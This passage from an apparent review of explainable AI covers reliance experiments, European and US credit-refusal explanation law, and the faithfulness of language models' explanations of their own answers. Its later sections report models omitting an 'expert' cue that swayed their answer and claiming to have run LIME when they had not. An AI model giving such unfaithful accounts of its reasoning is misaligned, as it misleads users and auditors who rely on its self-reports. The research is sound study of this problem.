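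Overall accuracy was much closer, at 57.0% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities, because students with explanations accepted the AI's correct answers more often (84.2% against 75.8%). If these rates held, the explanation group would do better once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. The four AI-assisted groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and all did far better than students working alone, who solved 24.6% of the puzzles.

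### Studies in which explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. They divided 80 students into four groups and again chose ten questions, six of which the AI (this time ChatGPT-5) got right.

| What students saw | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
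| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students with AI-written explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. This is notable because people working with an AI often do no better than the more accurate of the two would alone, a pattern for which Cohen and colleagues cite *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021). The improvement in accuracy is well supported, but the improvement in correcting errors is less certain because the paper prints the same test result for both, and one is probably a copying mistake. Even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no single form of support works best everywhere.

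Marks on an image can help doctors accept correct AI advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding in the brain on 50 head scans. Everyone read each scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, especially on difficult cases with bleeding.

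The study has since been published in The Lancet Digital Health, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports figures from that version. When the AI's prediction was correct, seeing it with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading the scan unaided. That would raise the accuracy of someone who is right 80% of the time unaided to 88%. The figure combines the benefits of the prediction and the annotations and leaves out cases where the AI was wrong, so we can't tell from it what the annotations added.

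Gaube and colleagues found that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. One reason may be that the AI was right in 80% of cases, so readers had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. A less accurate model could reverse the result. An earlier study led by Gaube had a similar outcome with chest X-rays. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that internal and emergency medicine doctors read the X-rays significantly better after receiving annotated advice.

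Step-by-step explanations in words may help specialists too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without advice and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis (p = 0.040).

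Part of this gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in about 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning step by step, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit, though this left fewer cases in which the advice could make a difference.

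Their figures give little support to their suggestion that the steps helped radiologists notice errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the step-by-step format and 30.6% with the short one.

In a much larger online experiment, reported in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 lay people to decide whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Explanations improved their performance, mainly when the AI was confident or the person was unsure. People who saw an explanation were also more likely to abandon a wrong first impression, even when the AI's recommendation was wrong too.

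Some positive results come from studies that can't isolate the effect of the explanation. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and read about 25% faster with heat maps. They always read the scans without heat maps first, so some or all of the improvement could have come from seeing the same scans a second time.

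### Whether the reader can check the explanation

A common account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when readers can use it to check the advice against the task. Spitzer and colleagues expect doctors to compare each step of an explanation with what they know. Xu and colleagues suggest that a doctor uses an explanation to test an existing hypothesis, while a lay person uses it to form a belief.

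Many of the findings are consistent with this. A doctor given an annotated brain scan can look at the marked area and check whether a bleed is visible. Someone answering an LSAT question can compare a written argument with the text of the question. But a lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border can't tell how irregular the border of a harmless mole can be.

The visual puzzles fit this account less well, because explanations didn't help even though everything needed to check an answer was on the page. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions takes a lot of mental effort. Requiring that checking be easy as well as possible is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute. The account also doesn't explain why the experts' explanations of the LSAT questions helped so much less than ChatGPT-5's, when students could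 check both in the same way.

Most of these experiments changed several things at once. Cohen and colleagues point out that the puzzles and the LSAT questions differed in the task, the model and the quality of the explanations. A direct test would keep the task and the model's errors the same and change only how much work it takes to verify the explanation.

If the account is right, an annotation that points to a real bleed helps a doctor even if the model based its prediction on something else in the scan, but it would mislead an engineer looking for a fault in the model.

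The account also suggests that explanations will help less with decisions that depend on future events. A loan officer can check whether the model used the right income, but can't tell from the application whether the applicant will repay.

People may also look for the wrong signs that an explanation is reliable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, found that the features of explanations that people trusted differed from those that predicted a correct answer.

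### Contrast, uncertainty, training and answering first

Miller's account suggests that explanations should compare the model's answer with the one the reader expected. The evidence so far is limited. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists a relevant study. According to its title, contrastive explanations that anticipate misconceptions can improve people's decision-making skills.

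Listing alternatives does not necessarily improve decisions. In one format that Spitzer and colleagues tested, GPT-4 gave the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. Radiologists who used it were not significantly more accurate than those without advice. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, they followed it 63% to 80% of the time, far more often than with the other formats. The list justified each diagnosis separately, without identifying what in the scan favoured one over another.

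Interactive explanations would let readers ask their own contrastive questions. One of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed wanted to start from a hypothesis and have the tool follow up on it. Kaur and colleagues recommend such tools but did not test one.

Showing people the model's uncertainty helps only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. In the visual puzzles, the network often spread its probabilities over several answers, which gave students a reason to look again. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer. In the skin study, the prediction-only group could see the model's confidence, and their accuracy still fell by 14.6 points when the model was wrong.

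A model's uncertainty can also be used to choose whether the person or the model decides. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the students' puzzle answers had been used only when the network's two highest probabilities were close, and the network's answers otherwise. They calculated this after the experiment from the same students' answers, so the method needs a new test.

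A tutorial does not seem to be enough training. Kaur and colleagues gave participants one, but only 5.6% could then accurately describe the score in a local explanation. Participants with longer experience in machine learning did read the charts more accurately. In the skin study, people with more years of medical training were also better at resisting bad advice. Lay participants who needed more help were easier to mislead. Those who never overcame a wrong prediction had been right 65.8% of the time before seeing any advice, compared with 72.5% for the rest.

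Cognitive forcing techniques are meant to make people think for themselves, for example by asking them to answer before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think*, an earlier study listed in the review of reliance measures, reports in its title that these techniques can reduce over-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several of them for checking AI-written plans and drafts, and most of the groups did not differ significantly in over-reliance.

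Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice. In their experiments, people generally deferred more when they saw the advice first, and the increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among doctors given written explanations. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy for doctors or lay people.

Answering first can also encourage people to ignore good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports on more than 300 medical professionals who always gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points, and rejecting correct advice was a bigger problem than accepting wrong advice. In the puzzle experiment where students answered first, those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time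 when they were most confident. High confidence makes students less likely to give up a correct answer, but also less likely to accept a correction when they are wrong.

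## What a person refused credit can be told

A lender that refuses credit has to explain the decision to someone who probably knows nothing about machine learning and may want to challenge it. The explanation has to be true of the model, stay the same if the software runs again, and be something the applicant can use. But the lender may have reason to reveal little, because a clear answer could expose a mistake or unlawful discrimination.

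### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Lawyers argued for years whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does.

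The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the agency should disclose at least CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

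The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she could give her view of the decision and contest it. It also ruled on several details:

- A mathematical formula alone does not suffice, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.
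- The person must be able to understand which of their data the decision used. The complexity of the system is no excuse.
- A national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.
- A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not rule out access to such information in general.

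The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue (Court of Justice press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the agency used a different score from the one it sent CK, it has to explain how it arrived at the score it used. The judgment doesn't prescribe an explanation method, although telling people how different data would have changed the result is close to a counterfactual explanation.

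The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. The Court of Justice answered only that she has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct. She may therefore have to rely on an authority or a court to find out whether the agency used the procedure the explanation describes.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. People can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right could help applicants whose cases a loan officer decides with a model's advice. The right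 applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the same high-risk classification, so applicants may have to wait until December 2027 to rely on it.

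### How American lenders pick their reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state its "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official commentary adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

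In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, stated in a circular that the duty to give reasons applies in full to lenders that use complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew that circular and a related one in 2025, along with other guidance. A final rule in April 2026 removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. The rule did not remove the duty to give reasons. Lenders with black-box models must still give applicants accurate reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's guidance on how the duty applies to such models.

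Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for picking the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The steps are:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name. For example, several measures of credit history may form one factor.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use the Shapley formula to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors. The score here is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse.
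4. Name the factors with the largest shares, up to a fixed number.

The last step is equivalent to ranking all possible notices of that length by the mean share of the factors each one names. Shanklin and colleagues treat this ranking as an implicit test of faithfulness and ask which of the choices built into it have support in the legal setting.

The choice of reference profile, like any choice of background data, can determine which reason comes first. Suppose a simpler model adds up points for two factors, and more points are better.

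| | Income | Payment history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Applicant who just passes | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| Strong applicant | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The refused applicant scores 15 points lower on income and 5 points lower on payment history than the applicant who just passes, so income is the main reason for the refusal. Compared with the strong applicant, the gaps are 20 points on income and 30 on payment history, so payment history is the main reason.

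Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law favours a reference close to the pass mark. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. The commentary's examples of acceptable methods also include a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. The law does not fully settle the matter, because the commentary's other example is a comparison with the average of all applicants.

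The law is less helpful for factors that matter only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Improvement if only this factor changes |
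|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and recent applications, which have the highest mean share, 2.75. But if the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, correcting that entry would improve the score more than changing either named factor. If the applicant's log-odds were 3.5 above the lender's limit, the correction alone would be enough for approval, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check the entry.

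Ranking factors by the last column would leave both factors out of the notice when either is enough to trigger a penalty, because changing only one achieves nothing. Shapley shares avoid this omission and don't count a joint effect twice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting leaves the choice of method open. A lender could instead present the interacting pair as a single reason with a share of 4, but would then have to explain to a lay reader that the two factors count only together.

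### Why reasons are not advice

A principal reason need not be something the applicant can change. Applicants can only lengthen their credit history by waiting, but if a short history was one of the main factors in the refusal, the notice has to name it. A lender that replaced it with something more useful to the applicant would be giving a false reason.

A change that would help an applicant can also involve a factor that was not a reason for the refusal. For example, above-average savings would not be a reason to refuse someone, but even more savings might raise their score to the pass mark.

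Researchers use the term recourse for advice on how to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish it from contestation, which means trying to get a past decision changed. Recourse assumes the refusal was correct and focuses on features the applicant can change, whereas contestation starts from the suspicion that something went wrong and often concerns features the applicant can't change, such as race or age. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

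Good advice also requires information that the model does not contain. A counterfactual describes what would have to be different, but not how to achieve it. Changing one feature can change another, as when an applicant uses savings to pay off debts. The same change may be easy for one person and impossible for another. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time the applicant reapplies.

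*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) adds that recourse should help the applicant repay the loan as well as get it. Advice that raises the score without making repayment more likely doesn't do this. For these reasons, a lender that wants to give advice should treat it as a separate task, run the proposed changes through the model, and label the result as advice.

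### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that local post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. Their argument has six steps:

1. An explanation helps people contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true.
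2. A lender that expects an applicant to use the explanation against it has no incentive to provide a revealing one.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for its output. Different methods describe different properties of the model, and many of them are plausible.
4. The lender chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model, so it can pick an explanation that suits it.
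5. An outside examiner can check whether an explanation is consistent with the model, but can't show that another plausible explanation would have been more correct.
6. Even this check requires the examiner to query the model. An examiner who can do that can test the model for discrimination directly and does not need the explanation.

They conclude that such explanations are either trivial or harmful in these settings, since an explanation can make a decision look objective when it is not. They do not extend this conclusion to debugging or research, where everyone involved wants the same thing.

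Their experiments mainly support steps 3 and 4. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated with one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained on random labels. Other researchers have shown that providers can deliberately make explanations look harmless.

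The third step is more convincing for attributions than for counterfactuals. A counterfactual such as "You would have got the loan with £5,000 more income" is true or false of the model, whichever method produced it. The lender therefore can't give just any answer, although it can choose which of many true counterfactuals to disclose.

Whether a lender's interests conflict with the applicant's depends on the case. A lender loses business when it refuses people who would have repaid, so it has some interest in finding honest mistakes. The conflict is clear when an explanation could reveal discrimination or lead to a claim for damages.

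The last step shows that an examiner who can query the model may not need explanations, but most applicants can't query it. Examiners can test only for problems they think of, as the earlier section on hidden faults showed.

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the Court of Justice would have to settle how far the GDPR requires explanations. In 2025 the Court ruled that the GDPR does require them, but it did not say how to choose between two accurate explanations that emphasise different factors.

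### Why an explanation rarely proves that a refusal was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what an applicant would have to show to get a refusal overturned by the lender's own standards. In their framework, the lender approves applicants whose estimated probability of repayment exceeds a threshold. A refusal is wrong if the true probability of repayment among people with the applicant's features is above that threshold.

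An explanation can't show this by itself, but it may conflict with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three kinds of conflict:

| Common-sense rule | Explanation that may conflict with it |
|---|---|
| Very similar applicants should get the same decision | A counterfactual that differs only slightly from the applicant |
| A higher income should not make approval less likely | A negative LIME coefficient for income |
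| Certain facts are enough to justify approval | An anchor that leads to refusal despite those facts |

They proved that, under certain conditions, such a conflict reveals an error somewhere near the applicant. The error need not affect the applicant's own decision, even if the common-sense rule is correct. The next table adapts one of their examples. The threshold is 0.5, the true probability of repayment equals the value of the only feature, and the model's estimate is twice the true probability for the values shown.

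| | Applicant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the feature | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| True probability of repayment | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Approve |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse |

The applicant can show that the model treats two very similar people differently. But the mistake was approving the other person, and refusing the applicant was correct.

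The argument is weaker for anchors. In the counterexample, the person does not meet the condition in the common-sense rule. If an applicant does meet a condition that really is sufficient for approval, the refusal is wrong. But the applicant could show this without an anchor, by pointing to the rule and the refusal, so the example still gives little support to using explanations.

Common-sense rules can also be wrong. A lender may rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

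Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence:

- **Disagreement among equally good models.** The lender trains many models by the same process and reports how many would approve the applicant.
- **Wrong data.** The applicant proves that a recorded value is wrong and that the model would approve the corrected application.
- **Evidence the model did not consider.** For instance, the applicant may have signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month.

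Disagreement among models is the weakest of these. Suppose that 30 of 100 equally good models approve the applicant and 70 refuse. At least 30 of the models must be wrong about this applicant, because 70 are wrong if approval is correct and 30 are wrong if refusal is correct. This is a good reason to look at the case again, but it doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake.

An applicant has a much stronger case if the lender used wrong data, because the lender could reject that case only by doubting its own model. For applicants who offer new evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the models are as accurate as the information allows. This holds in general only if the lender's threshold is 50%. With a stricter threshold, more information may lead the lender to refuse more people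 who would have repaid. It still can't increase the expected cost of the lender's errors if the lender weighs bad loans against missed good ones as its threshold implies.

They argue that the GDPR may already give people access to such evidence, since it includes a right to express one's point of view. The 2025 judgment supports part of this reading, because it confirms the right to check one's data and accepts information about how different data would change the result. It does not mention disagreement among models.

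Huang and Grote set a lower standard for contestation, asking only whether the information shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. A conflict with common sense may meet this standard even if it would not justify overturning the decision. An applicant may also have grounds unrelated to accuracy. If a lender would have approved the same application from a white applicant, that counterfactual is a reason to demand a review, however well the model predicts repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave these grounds aside.

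### Prescribed methods, auditors and direct tests

A regulator could answer part of Bordt and colleagues' argument by prescribing the explanation method, its settings and the reference population, such as applicants who only just passed, instead of leaving these choices to the lender. The method need not be the only correct one, as long as it suits the purpose of the notice and every lender has to use it. The rule could also require enough background data to prevent the changes in ranking that Hwang and colleagues found in credit data.

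Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone can find uniquely reasonable settings, and they note that the lender would still choose the model. They trained two models on diabetes data that agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations for a prediction that both models made. This objection is weaker if each explanation is faithful to its own model, as in the earlier example of income and bank deposits, because the lender would then be choosing how it makes its decisions and not just how it describes them.

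Auditors can check that a lender followed the prescribed method. The 2025 judgment makes this easier because companies can't use trade secrets to keep information from the authority or court handling a dispute. An auditor with the source code and training data could also retrain the model and compare the results. Bordt and colleagues warn that this takes considerable staff and resources, and that even full access leaves the developer some room for manipulation.

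An examiner can test directly for discrimination without relying on the lender's explanations. The examiner can submit pairs of applications that differ only in race, or compare approval rates between groups using data the examiner has chosen.

Huang and Grote want applicants to be able to run their own tests, with a limited number of queries and help from a case worker. An applicant might not know which facts matter, and a case worker would know the law and have seen similar cases. The limit is necessary because someone with many answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people.

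A small number of queries can easily miss discrimination. A model might refuse a Black woman, and still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but approve her if both were changed. Testing every combination of changes takes three queries for two such features and 31 for five, even if each feature has only two possible values. Huang and Grote accept that case workers and repeated queries cost money, and that people who learn how a model works may use that knowledge to manipulate their applications.

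Finding wrong data is much easier. Huang and Grote describe a woman called Aisha whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio and gave a limit she already met. If the bank showed her the record and asked her to confirm it, she could point out the mistake, and the bank could run the application again.

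## When a language model explains its own answer

A user can ask a language model to explain its answer. The reply is a post-hoc explanation, but no separate procedure produces it. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches follow fixed steps, so a reader who knows the method knows what its output is supposed to mean. For instance, a SHAP value of 3/8 is a share of a defined difference. A language model's statement that an applicant's income "was a major concern" has no such definition. It could mean that a higher income would have changed the answer, that income mattered more than any other factor, or only that low income is a common reason for refusing loans.

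Asking a model for numbers does not solve this problem. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), Teofili, Firmani and colleagues had three language models decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, described the same thing, and score how much each field had contributed to the decision. They then asked how the models had worked out the scores. ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME, including its weighting formula, but in several replies it called the scores "illustrative placeholders". Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave at least seven different accounts of its method over 20 pairs of records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently described a rough rule and added that it had not run the full LIME algorithm. None of the three models had run it, because LIME needs the model's output on many altered inputs.

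The text is still usually convincing. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call such explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They point out that developers optimise language models to write coherent, helpful text, and that the models tend to agree with their users. Fluent justifications of wrong answers can mislead people, as the skin-cancer experiment showed.

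Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this as a separate form of explanation. A chain of thought can influence the answer that follows it, unlike an explanation written afterwards, so findings about one do not automatically apply to the other.

### The hint test

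To catch an explanation leaving out a cause, researchers need a cause they are sure of. The hint test creates one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a particular option, such as a remark that an expert chose it.
3. If the answer moves to that option, treat the cue as the cause.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

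Miles Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023 on reasoning written before the answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes the cue as either a suggested answer or a set of worked examples in which the answer was always A. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the same approach to reasoning models, which write at length before answering.

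Results for this kind of reasoning vary widely with the hint. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash acknowledged plain hints to the correct answer at rates often below 10%, although the hints made them more accurate. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the acknowledgment rate ranged from 36.4% for hints that expressed confidence to 71.8% for hints that appealed to authority. Those percentages include runs in which the model did not choose the hinted option, so they don't measure how often it failed to mention a hint that had influenced its answer.

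Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran the test on explanations written after the answer. The cue was a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, and that option was always wrong. Each model answered 2,116 questions with and without the cue.

| Model | Rise in choosing the hinted option | Explanations that attributed the answer to the cue |
|---|---|---|
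| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

Even the 6.43% overstates how often Qwen3-8B disclosed the expert's influence, because most of the mentions came when the model had resisted the cue. Its explanations mentioned the expert in 16.7% of those cases, but in only 3.1% of the cases where it had followed the cue.

The models were small, and Eftekharizadeh cut every explanation off after 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words. A search for mentions that the software had missed found only eight in 8,464 explanations, and seven of those eight broke off just before the word "expert" or a similar noun. The search could not find mentions that would have come after the cutoff, so the rates for full-length explanations could be higher.

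Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not have recognised the cue, in which case its explanation shouldn't be expected to mention it. This seems unlikely for plain hints. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, models confirmed seeing the hint about 90% of the time, although they could have checked by rereading the prompt.

Another reply is that a hint can shape the reasoning without appearing in it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives an example in which the reasoning produced with the hint skipped options such as glaciers and grasslands and went on to the hinted answer. A reader could follow how the model reached that answer without learning why it reasoned that way. This argument defends reasoning that comes before the answer much more than an explanation written afterwards, which played no part in producing the answer.

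### Predicting the model's other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a different test, which measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

Suppose a model reads a description of a patient, answers that the patient has heart disease, and explains why. The observer, which is another language model, sees the description, the answer and a second patient who differs in one or two features. It predicts the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues then calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

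normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means that they made predictions worse.

The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups. The order of answer and explanation was random, so the results include explanations written before the answer as well as after it. Five models served as observers, and the accuracies in the table are averaged across them.

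| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Cases where all five observers were wrong despite the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

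Explanations from each of the 18 models improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Beyond a modest size, larger models did not reliably do better.

Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column "highly misleading". In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that driving on would kill the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

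Some cases in that column are less clear. The count includes any question that all five observers got wrong with the explanation, even if they would also have got it wrong without it. Some answers were also hard to predict because the models do not always answer the same question the same way. An observer that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it.

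The normalized gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on the diabetes data and 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where explanations from several smaller models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain there was −30.4%.

Part of the gain came from correcting a common error. Without an explanation, observers wrongly expected the answer to change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same, depending on the observer. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. The two strongest observers, which made this error least, gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

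People seem to gain even less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to variations on general-knowledge questions. When they saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when the new question depended on a criterion the explanation had stated, but helped little when the question changed a condition the explanation had not covered.

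Hong and Roth also used language models as judges to compare explanations written after the answer with reasoning written before it. The two were about equally useful. Explanations written afterward improved the weaker judge's accuracy by 31.5 points and the stronger judge's by 15.6, while reasoning written beforehand improved them by 30.2 and 14.9.

### How an explanation can omit a cause and still help

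The hint test and the observer test can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose a language model approves loan applicants who have a steady income and no overdue payments, but also approves anyone whose file contains a branch manager's recommendation.

A language model approves a loan for an applicant with a steady income, no arrears and no recommendation. Its explanation is that approval requires both a steady income and no arrears. Anyone who reads this will correctly predict the decision for every other applicant without a recommendation. The model then approves an applicant with arrears because of a recommendation, but its explanation is that the applicant's steady income outweighs the arrears. This explanation fails the hint test because it omits the recommendation. If only 2% of files contain a recommendation, the failure will barely affect an average over ordinary applicants,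 and if none of the test files contain one, it will not affect the average at all.

An explanation such as "I chose B because the expert did" could also pass the hint test without helping anyone predict the model's answer to a question that doesn't include an expert's choice.

Mayne and colleagues drew their similar questions from ordinary records and planted no cues, so their results provide little evidence about answers caused by cues. They criticise hint tests because stronger models follow cues less often, which leaves fewer changed answers to examine. However, models in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* still chose the hinted option 45.5% of the time when the hint played on their tendency to agree with the user.

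The observer test better suits a doctor who wants to know how a model would judge similar patients. An auditor looking for an improper influence needs something like the hint test, because an explanation that is right about most applicants can still omit that influence. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models hide their use of sensitive features. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The researchers leave open whether explanations would remain as useful if a model had an incentive to conceal its reasons.

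### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

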